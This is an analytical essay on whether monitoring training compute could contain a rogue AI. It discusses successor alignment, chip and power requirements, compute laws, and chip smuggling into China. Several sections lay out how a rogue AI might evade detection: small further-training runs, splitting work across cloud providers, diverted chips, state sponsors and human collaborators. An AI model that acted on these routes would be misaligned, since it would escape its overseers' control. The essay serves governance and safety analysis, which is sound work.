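# Uncooperative states, complicit companies and human helpers as limits on controlling a rogue AI through its training

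## Why training a successor is thought to expose a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any government, toward goals they did not set. There is no known case of one training a more capable version of itself. The step matters for containment because training a powerful AI takes thousands of specialised chips working together, usually in a large data centre that draws a lot of electricity. An AI could perhaps leave a laboratory unnoticed, but to become much more capable it would need hardware that people make, sell, house and power, and any of those people might notice. Whether they would notice and act depends on the states, companies and individuals who control the hardware, some of whom may have reasons to help the AI.

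A successor is a new or further-trained model that a rogue AI produces to replace or extend itself. A model is the neural network at the core of an AI system, and its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a model into design, training and enhancement. During training the model learns from vast amounts of data, which takes more computation than any other part of development. Enhancement, or further training, adjusts an existing model, for example by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. In early 2024, further training typically took far less computation than the original training. The gap has narrowed since then, as developers have put more computation into training by reward, but an AI that improves an existing model still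 needs less hardware than one that trains a model from scratch.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP. Analysts often measure the capacity of a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Compute governance means rules that track, allocate or restrict compute as a way to govern AI.

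### Would a rogue AI want a successor?

The usual assumption is that a rogue AI would try to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter will probably help an agent get whatever it is after.

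The smarter system may have different goals from the AI that trains it. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends, and an AI that makes another AI has to do this too. In *Successor alignment*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, elifland and niplav call this the successor alignment problem, which an AI must solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to it.

The fullest argument that this problem should hold an AI back comes from a law professor, Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He takes the standard case for fearing advanced AI and turns it around. In the standard case, a highly capable system can have any goal at all; nearly any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources; and alignment is hard. None of those premises mentions who builds the system. So if they give humans a reason to fear a more capable AI, they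 give the AI that might build one the same reason. (He adds that words like "fear" can be metaphors throughout. The argument needs only an AI that behaves as if it had goals and beliefs.)

Salib thinks an AI can't align a successor with itself just by copying in its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training, even though this option seems to give it an advantage over a human builder. Suppose the formula gives an AI credit for each paper clip it makes. A successor with the same formula gets credit for its own paper clips, so the first AI has built a stronger competitor for the same steel. Tying both AIs to one shared score could avoid this, but a trained system may instead pursue some other goal that happened to go along with a high score during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment Salib recounts, an AI earned reward for opening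 chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, though half were now useless.

A rogue AI whose goal differs from the one it was trained to pursue can't pass that goal on to a successor by copying its own training formula. That goal is spread across its weights in a form nobody can yet read, so to find it, the AI would have to solve the same interpretation problem that human researchers face. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

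In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly retrained two families of open models on their own outputs, with harmless feedback. The models refused harmful requests at first but came to comply with many of them over successive rounds, while their performance on mathematics and on following instructions held up. This is evidence about a rogue AI training a successor only by analogy, because a tendency to refuse is not a goal and these were fairly small models with no plans for their own future. It does show that a trait can be lost over rounds of retraining without anyone intending it, and that tests of ability won't necessarily reveal the loss.

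### Three capabilities and the order they arrive in

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on three abilities, which could arrive in any order: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might be a threat, and aligning that version. An AI that can improve itself will go ahead if it doesn't see the risk or if it knows how to align the improved version. It will hesitate if it sees the risk but doesn't know how to remove it.

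| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans, on Salib's first estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves immediately and never pauses | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
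| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves as far as it can once it is able to | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves as far as it can once it is able to | High |

He expects easier capabilities to come first, and he ranks seeing the risk as easiest, then self-improvement, then alignment. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might turn on its maker, but only a handful can push AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Seeing the risk should also come before deliberate self-improvement because an AI can't set about improving itself deliberately until it understands that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones, which is most of what it needs to see the danger. If this is right, an AI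 of roughly human ability should stop and work on alignment before it trains anything stronger than itself.

He argues that most of the orders he marks as dangerous would be likely only if alignment were an easy problem, in which case humans would probably solve it too. This assumes that the problem is about equally hard for humans and AIs. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that defends letting trustworthy AIs build their own successors, gives a reason to doubt that. AI systems might find it easier than humans do to interpret an AI's mind, since they might "think" in the same language. The essay also points out that no AI needs to align something vastly smarter than itself, because each generation only has to align a slightly more capable one, which then does the same for the next.

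A rogue AI could take the same small steps as a trustworthy one. Small steps make each alignment problem easier, but they also create more chances for something to go wrong, and the loss that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured was gradual. An AI taking many small steps would have reason to check each one, and both the steps and the checks use compute.

The case for hesitation has two further weaknesses. First, if ninety-nine rogue AIs out of a hundred refrain from training a successor, the hundredth still trains one, because it is careless, overestimates its methods, or doesn't care whether its goals survive. Second, an AI that expects a rival or a human laboratory to overtake it may prefer a risky successor to certain obsolescence. Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code, and that at first there would be very few of them.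 That is possible, but human laboratories would still go on training models whatever the AIs agreed.

The successor alignment problem therefore gives a rogue AI a reason to wait, but it would be unwise to treat it as a barrier. The website essay also disagrees with Salib less than the titles suggest. Its claim is about AIs that will eventually be able to change themselves freely, and it says that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. An AI that could read and edit its own weights at will would have solved much of the problem that gives an AI without that ability a reason to wait.

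AIs have become more capable of doing the training themselves since 2024, when Salib wrote that GPT-4 did not appear to be very good at machine learning research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch in whatever environment it had. It did so after a single prompt that gave no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them and evaluated the results, apparently with some success. The new model was still poor, far worse than the AI that made it, which Conitzer attributes largely to scale. An AI can now carry out the steps of training a model without a person, but this one lacked compute.

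### The conflict between hiding and training

This is where the argument for control begins. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short forum essay, describes an escaped AI as having three tasks that get in each other's way. It must hide from humans and from other AIs, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies and hardware. Spelled out as steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Other AI projects keep improving, with open access to compute, so a rogue AI that stays as it is falls behind them.
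2. To keep up it needs a more capable successor, and a successor needs training.
3. Training at the scale that matters takes a large number of chips for a sustained period, together with the power and the money to run them.
4. Chips, power and money come from suppliers, who can see what they supply.
5. A rogue AI that trains a successor therefore becomes easier to find, and one that avoids this stays weak.

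The essay acknowledges that an AI could alternate between lying low and training. That would take time, which the AI is short of while everyone else is improving.

A reader of the essay objected that large training runs are not hard to keep secret, since hardly anyone knows what the AI start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have trained. The reply was that the companies providing the start-ups' data centres "presumably" know who their customers are.

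This brief exchange between forum commenters raises a point that the step-by-step version obscures. Those start-ups keep secrets from the public, but their landlords, banks and chip suppliers know they exist. Whether a rogue AI would be exposed depends on whether its supplier finds out who the customer is and tells anyone. Without a know-your-customer check, which requires a seller to establish who is really buying or renting and for what use, that "presumably" is unsupported.

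Monitors could also detect a rogue AI's training run without knowing whose it is. Most AI compute is used to run existing models, as Sastry and colleagues note, so a data centre at full load is usually not training anything. Even where an inspector can tell that a large training run is under way, a rogue AI's run would look much like anyone else's. The forum essay describes a rogue AI as, in some sense, just another AI start-up, one that has to hide its owners and its final goals. Monitors would have to distinguish it from other start-ups.

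### How compute governance would use it

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is a better means of controlling AI than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable. Chips are physical objects, so people can be denied them, whereas files can be copied. The quantity of compute is measurable, and a few firms dominate several key stages of making AI chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to do three things, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. They had mainly human developers in mind, but all three apply fairly directly to a rogue AI.

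Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud providers and developers could be required to report large training runs. An international registry of who holds which AI chips has been proposed, and a more recent proposal for an international agreement would also include chip registration. Monitoring could also show what kind of work chips are doing without revealing its contents. Visibility is the function that matters first for catching a rogue AI, because nobody can stop a training run they don't know about.

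Allocation is influence over which systems get built, when and by whom. It includes steering compute toward beneficial projects and changing the overall pace of progress. It would affect a rogue AI mostly by making chips scarce, since if most of the world's supply goes to known buyers for known purposes, less is left for an unknown buyer. Allocation also affects the speed of legitimate projects, which a rogue AI has to keep up with.

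Ideas for enforcement, the ability to make people comply, are more speculative. They include physical limits on how many chips can work together, chips that an authority could disable remotely, and arrangements in which a risky run cannot start without the consent of several parties. If any of these worked reliably, it would not depend on someone noticing in time, which is a large advantage over a reporting rule.

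The paper's authors disagree about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. The paper also lists ways the approach can fail: better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and controls create incentives to evade them. It recommends exempting small-scale compute from governance to protect privacy and ordinary computing. That is sensible for people, but it would also exempt a rogue AI with modest compute needs.

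### What the law requires today

Existing law covers a small part of this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its serious risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents.

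California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, and counts further training toward the total. Developers of these models must publish information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

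For a time, the United States had a federal rule that came closer to monitoring the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe an executive order of October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and about large computing clusters and their locations. A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach the training threshold in under twelve days. The order also provided for reports on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a run of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

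The two laws now in force put their duties on developers. That makes sense for a company with lawyers and a reputation, but much less for a rogue AI, which won't file the required reports. Neither law obliges chip sellers or data centres to report who is training what, and there is no worldwide register of chips. At most, the filings could help an inspector list who should be running very large training runs, so that a run by anyone else would stand out. The inspector would still need a way to detect those other runs.

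### Harm without a successor

The main objection is that a rogue AI may not need a successor. It can copy itself, and a copy needs only enough hardware to run on. Salib himself says that an AI that never improves could still hack, deceive people and control weapons, and he considers the dangers from even AI short of superintelligence comparable in scale to nuclear war or pandemics.

Some forms of rogue activity are closer to happening than successor training. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an independent assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment involves no training run, so monitoring only for training runs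 would miss it.

Copying has limits as a route to power. Copies are no smarter than the original, though many working together can do more than one. They can also become rivals if the original's goal refers to itself. If the goal is to "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy will aim to maximise the metal that it bends itself. Salib expects goals of this kind to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. Copies would not become rivals in this way if their goal were about the state of the world and any copy's success counted equally towards it.

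Despite the objection, monitoring training runs can still help limit how much more capable a rogue AI becomes. It does nothing about harm the AI can already do, so it comes too late if the AI is already capable of catastrophe. If the AI isn't, preventing it from training a successor keeps it near its present level while developers and governments build better defences. This helps for as long as the AI remains behind the newer systems on the human side, provided those systems stay under control.

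### Four assumptions

Even this narrower claim depends on four things being true.

Training a successor can expose a rogue AI only if the run is large enough to notice. If better algorithms or further training of an existing model can produce a useful successor on a small amount of hardware, the run may never reach that size. Conitzer similarly suggests that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself.

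Training a successor can expose a rogue AI only if someone monitors the place where the hardware is. A non-cooperating jurisdiction is a country that does not monitor training runs, or refuses to share what it knows or to act on it. Chips can get there by diversion, the movement of chips from a lawful sale to a buyer or country the rules forbid. One proposed remedy is location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country its owner claims. A state sponsor is a government that knowingly supplies a rogue AI with compute, money or protection. It is worse than a country that fails to monitor, because it has reason to stop others from monitoring too.

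Controlling a rogue AI through its training depends on the owners of the hardware refusing a training job or reporting it. But a cloud company earns money from the customers it doesn't question, and how well a know-your-customer check works depends on how much the company wants to know who the customer is.

Finally, the people involved must not help the AI. A human collaborator is a person who helps a rogue AI, knowingly or not, and can supply the things an AI most obviously lacks, such as a legal name and a bank account. In the forum essay on contradictory tasks, the author expects the strongest competitor of an AI in hiding to be one that never hides, because it has convinced the owner of a large AI company that the two of them want the same thing. That AI would not need to conceal a training run, since the company would announce it.

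## How much computing power a successor needs

The size of a training run largely decides whether anyone could notice it, and that size is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × time in seconds

*Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, includes a worked example for an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. A V100 can perform at most 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. Epoch assumes that the run achieved 30 percent of this peak, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 operations (FLOP).

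A training run's utilisation is the share of its chips' peak computing speed that it achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

An H100 chip peaks at just under 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If we round that to 10^15 and assume 40 percent utilisation, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in that time.

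| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 megawatts | $690 million |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 376,000 | 520 megawatts | $1.8 billion |

The power figures follow Epoch's method of multiplying 700 watts per H100 by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. The rent is within the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

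The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI still listed it in 2026 as the largest known training run, though larger ones have probably happened since. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the same forum, gets a similar number from about 200,000 H100s, which 300 megawatts can power, running for three months at 40 percent utilisation. That calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast, so on the same assumption the last row of the table needs only half as many chips. These are informed guesses from outside the companies.

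The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is about four times what the run in the last row requires.

A rogue AI that can't get enough chips could use fewer of them for longer, since 1,450 chips do in 200 days what 2,900 do in 100. Ordinary developers have also lengthened their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, though that source of growth may end around 2027. Chips and methods keep improving, so a run that is stretched too far will finish after one that starts later on better hardware. A longer run also gives people more time to notice it.

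### Training from scratch or from an existing model

A rogue AI could make a successor in three ways. It could train a frontier model (one about as capable as the best of its day) from scratch. It could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further. Or it could train a copy of its own weights further. The compute needed varies by a factor of a hundred or more across these methods.

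| Successor | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for 100 days | What others could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model from scratch | 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | 29,000 to 376,000 | The site, its power supply and the purchase or rental of the chips |
| Open-weight model with heavy further training | About 10^25 | 2,500 to 5,000 | The cloud account or the chip purchase |
| The AI's own weights trained further | 10^24 to 4 × 10^26 | 290 to 113,000 | Very little at the low end, as much as a frontier run at the high end |

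OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a frontier model released in early 2025, from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that this took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have also trained models across many small sites connected over the internet, but the largest such runs used about a thousandth of frontier compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that, as the number of sites grows, the compute needed for the same result could rise to several times what a single site would need.

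The best recent example of further training on someone else's model comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first trained it on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Cursor reports coding scores comparable to those of the best systems, although the resulting model specializes in coding.

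Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson says the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute used to train Composer 2 (Particle.news, *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had.

This can be converted into FLOP with the rule of thumb that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model learns from). Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token, so the calculation uses the smaller number. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the base model took 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's training took roughly 9 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25. That is close to the level where the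 EU's duties for the largest models begin. But a few thousand chips would be enough for that much training, and smuggled chips alone might supply them.

The evidence on developers' further training of their own models is older. Epoch assumed that further training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series of late 2024, took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the models they started from. That would be 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and 1.3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP for one trained with 1.3 × 10^27. Further training can take more compute than training the base model did, as it did for Composer 2, so 30 percent isn't an upper limit.

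The chip counts for further training are probably too low. In reinforcement learning the model spends most of its time producing attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 10 percent, every chip count based on 40 percent would quadruple, though the smallest run in the table would still need only about 1,200 H100s.

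The three options also differ in how hard they make the successor alignment problem. A model trained from scratch has none of the AI's goals, and an open-weight model has whatever its developer trained into it. A copy of the AI's own weights starts with the AI's goals, but they may not survive further training, given the gradual loss of refusals that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured. An AI worried about its goals therefore has the most reason to choose the option that can take the least compute, which would make it harder to catch by the size of its training run.

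How easily a training run can be detected depends on what monitors look for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network traffic for billing, but those records don't cover privately owned hardware or show what a customer does at another provider. Large training runs also draw high power steadily, which an electricity company can see. But climate simulations and financial modelling can show similar power use, and no published study gives the false-alarm rate for monitoring based on power alone.

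Software that combines several signals does better. Ansari reports a classifier that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That result came from cooperative systems, and researchers haven't systematically tested such classifiers against users trying to fool them.

Training a frontier model from scratch would therefore be hard to hide from suppliers and from anyone watching large sites. Further training on a few thousand chips would be visible mainly to the company that sold or rented out the chips. Further training on a few hundred would look like ordinary business even to that company, unless the company asked who the customer was.

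### Why one run is unlikely to be enough

The figures so far cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. An AI that is confident in its alignment methods might need only that run, but one that isn't would have to train a version, test whether its goals carried over to the new model, change the method and train again.

Human developers already use most of their compute for work other than final training runs, more for capability than for alignment. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final runs of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. They made up 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For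 each dollar spent on a final run, the companies spent roughly four to ten dollars in total.

Denain and Wu caution that they measured money rather than FLOP, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Money is arguably the better measure for a rogue AI, because it pays for time on chips, which the AI has to get from somebody whether or not it keeps the chips busy. If the same ratios held for an AI with 29,000 H100s, a project with a 100-day final run would take up those chips for 440 to 1,040 days in total.

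The ratios might not hold for a rogue AI, because it could skip experiments that others have already done. A company behind the frontier should be able to learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The AI could also experiment on small models. Before the full run, Cursor's team tested their method on a smaller model at three levels of compute and found that better results in the first phase predicted better results in the second.

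Neither shortcut helps as much with alignment. Developers publish methods for making models better at coding, but not for making a model share the goals of one particular rogue AI. And a small model that keeps the right goals may be weak evidence that a large one will, especially if only the large one can notice that it is being tested or make its own plans.

Cursor's experience shows on a small scale why the trials can't all come first. During reinforcement learning, the team saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only one of its tools, and responded by adding new rewards during the run. These habits were harmless and visible in the output. A change in the model's goals would be harder to spot, and an AI that found one late in training its successor might have to discard the run.

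Suppose an AI trains its own weights further with 10^25 FLOP per attempt and needs ten attempts. Running them one after another on 2,900 H100s takes about two years and nine months. Running all ten at once takes 100 days but requires 29,000 H100s, and the AI can't use what it learns from one attempt to improve the next.

Trials therefore add a lot to the total compute, but they don't necessarily make any single run larger. A rule that applies only to individual runs above some size could miss all of them. Ansari describes a better proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours over time and flag the account as it nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A customer could still evade this by splitting the work between providers.

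### Cheaper training and a rising frontier

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and model designs, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Published estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Training a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. With a threefold reduction each year, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 9,600 H100s next year and 3,200 the year after. With a 60-fold reduction, it would take about 480 next year and 8 the year after.

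I wouldn't plan around eight chips, but the slow estimate is uncomfortable enough.

 Within two years it brings a frontier-sized project down to the scale of Cursor's.

The estimates differ so much partly because people count different things as algorithmic progress. Some of the measured gain comes from better training data, and some from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. A rogue AI could try the same, but distillation mainly helps a model catch up with a stronger one, and it is less clear how it would help an AI already at the frontier.

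Training methods can matter as much as scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* adds that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

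AI chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch estimates that their performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, this cuts the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

Training compute for the leading language models, however, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer whose largest run took 29,000 H100s would need the equivalent of 145,000 a year later to keep up. Developers' total capacity has grown too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, had about 615,000. A rogue AI with 29,000 would have had less than 2 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

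This growth may slow. Nesov projects training runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which implies that compute grows roughly fourfold a year until 2028 and a little over twofold a year after that. He also expects developers to run short of fresh training data, so that each increase in compute improves models less. Slower progress by leading developers would make it easier for a rogue AI to keep up.

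A rogue AI with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind the leading developers even if it knew every method they know. Both would benefit equally from better algorithms, but the developers would also increase their compute by a factor of 5 each year. To keep up, the AI would need either a growing supply of chips or a method that the developers lack.

As the frontier advances, an AI trying to compete with it has to run ever larger and more visible projects. But if some fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the training run that monitors have to catch gets smaller every year.

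## What chip smuggling shows about leaks in hardware controls

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them there anyway. Nobody has linked this trade to a rogue AI, but it is the best-measured case of hardware leaking past a control, and it has moved far more than the few thousand chips a rogue AI would need to train a modest successor.

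### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted chips above a certain performance, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which was slow enough to be legal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

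BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. It had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it was much better suited to running models than to training them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before BIS restricted them in April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

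In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest any government has come to a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It would have sorted countries into three groups, capped the computing power most of them could import, and limited China's use of cloud services abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration then loosened its policy on sales to China. It let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, although China soon restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed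 half the number sent to American customers and that an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and the first deliveries came in August. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales figure. At $25,000 each, roughly the price in several smuggling cases, $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips.

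Until November 2026, US export rules covered shipping a chip but generally not renting out access to it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity. A Chinese company could therefore train models in Malaysia on chips it could not bring into China.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this amount equals about 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so the threshold is well below the computing power needed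 for a frontier training run. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch reached it by estimating both how many chips were diverted from lawful supply chains and how many were resold in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

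Epoch's diversion estimate starts from court cases and newspaper investigations, according to which about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were allegedly diverted in 2024 and 2025. Nearly nine tenths of that total comes from two cases, which concern employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

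Estimating the total amount of diverted compute from the known amount requires the detection rate, the share that has come to light, which nobody knows. Epoch assumes a median of about 25 percent, influenced by estimates that 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud come to light. Its main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent.

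A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 530,000 H100e is the total at a detection rate of 25 percent, the detected part, after Epoch's reductions, is about 130,000. Dividing that by other rates gives other totals:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1.3 million |
| 25 percent | 530,000 |
| 60 percent | 220,000 |
| 80 percent | 170,000 |

Epoch's own model instead draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a range. But the rough version shows that the mismatch between 60 and 80 percent has little effect on the total. The low end of the detection rate matters much more, because the total is well over a million if investigators have found only a tenth of the smuggling.

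Epoch assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable for estimating how many chips reached China, but the rate is a poor guide to how often investigators would catch a diversion in time to stop a rogue AI. A shipment uncovered a year later counts as detected, but a 100-day training run would be over by then. Investigators probably discover a much smaller share of diversions within 100 days than they eventually do.

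Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the H20 restrictions had pushed up demand and one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It then adds chips that companies import for themselves, assuming that about 82 percent of the total passes through sellers whom reporters could find. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

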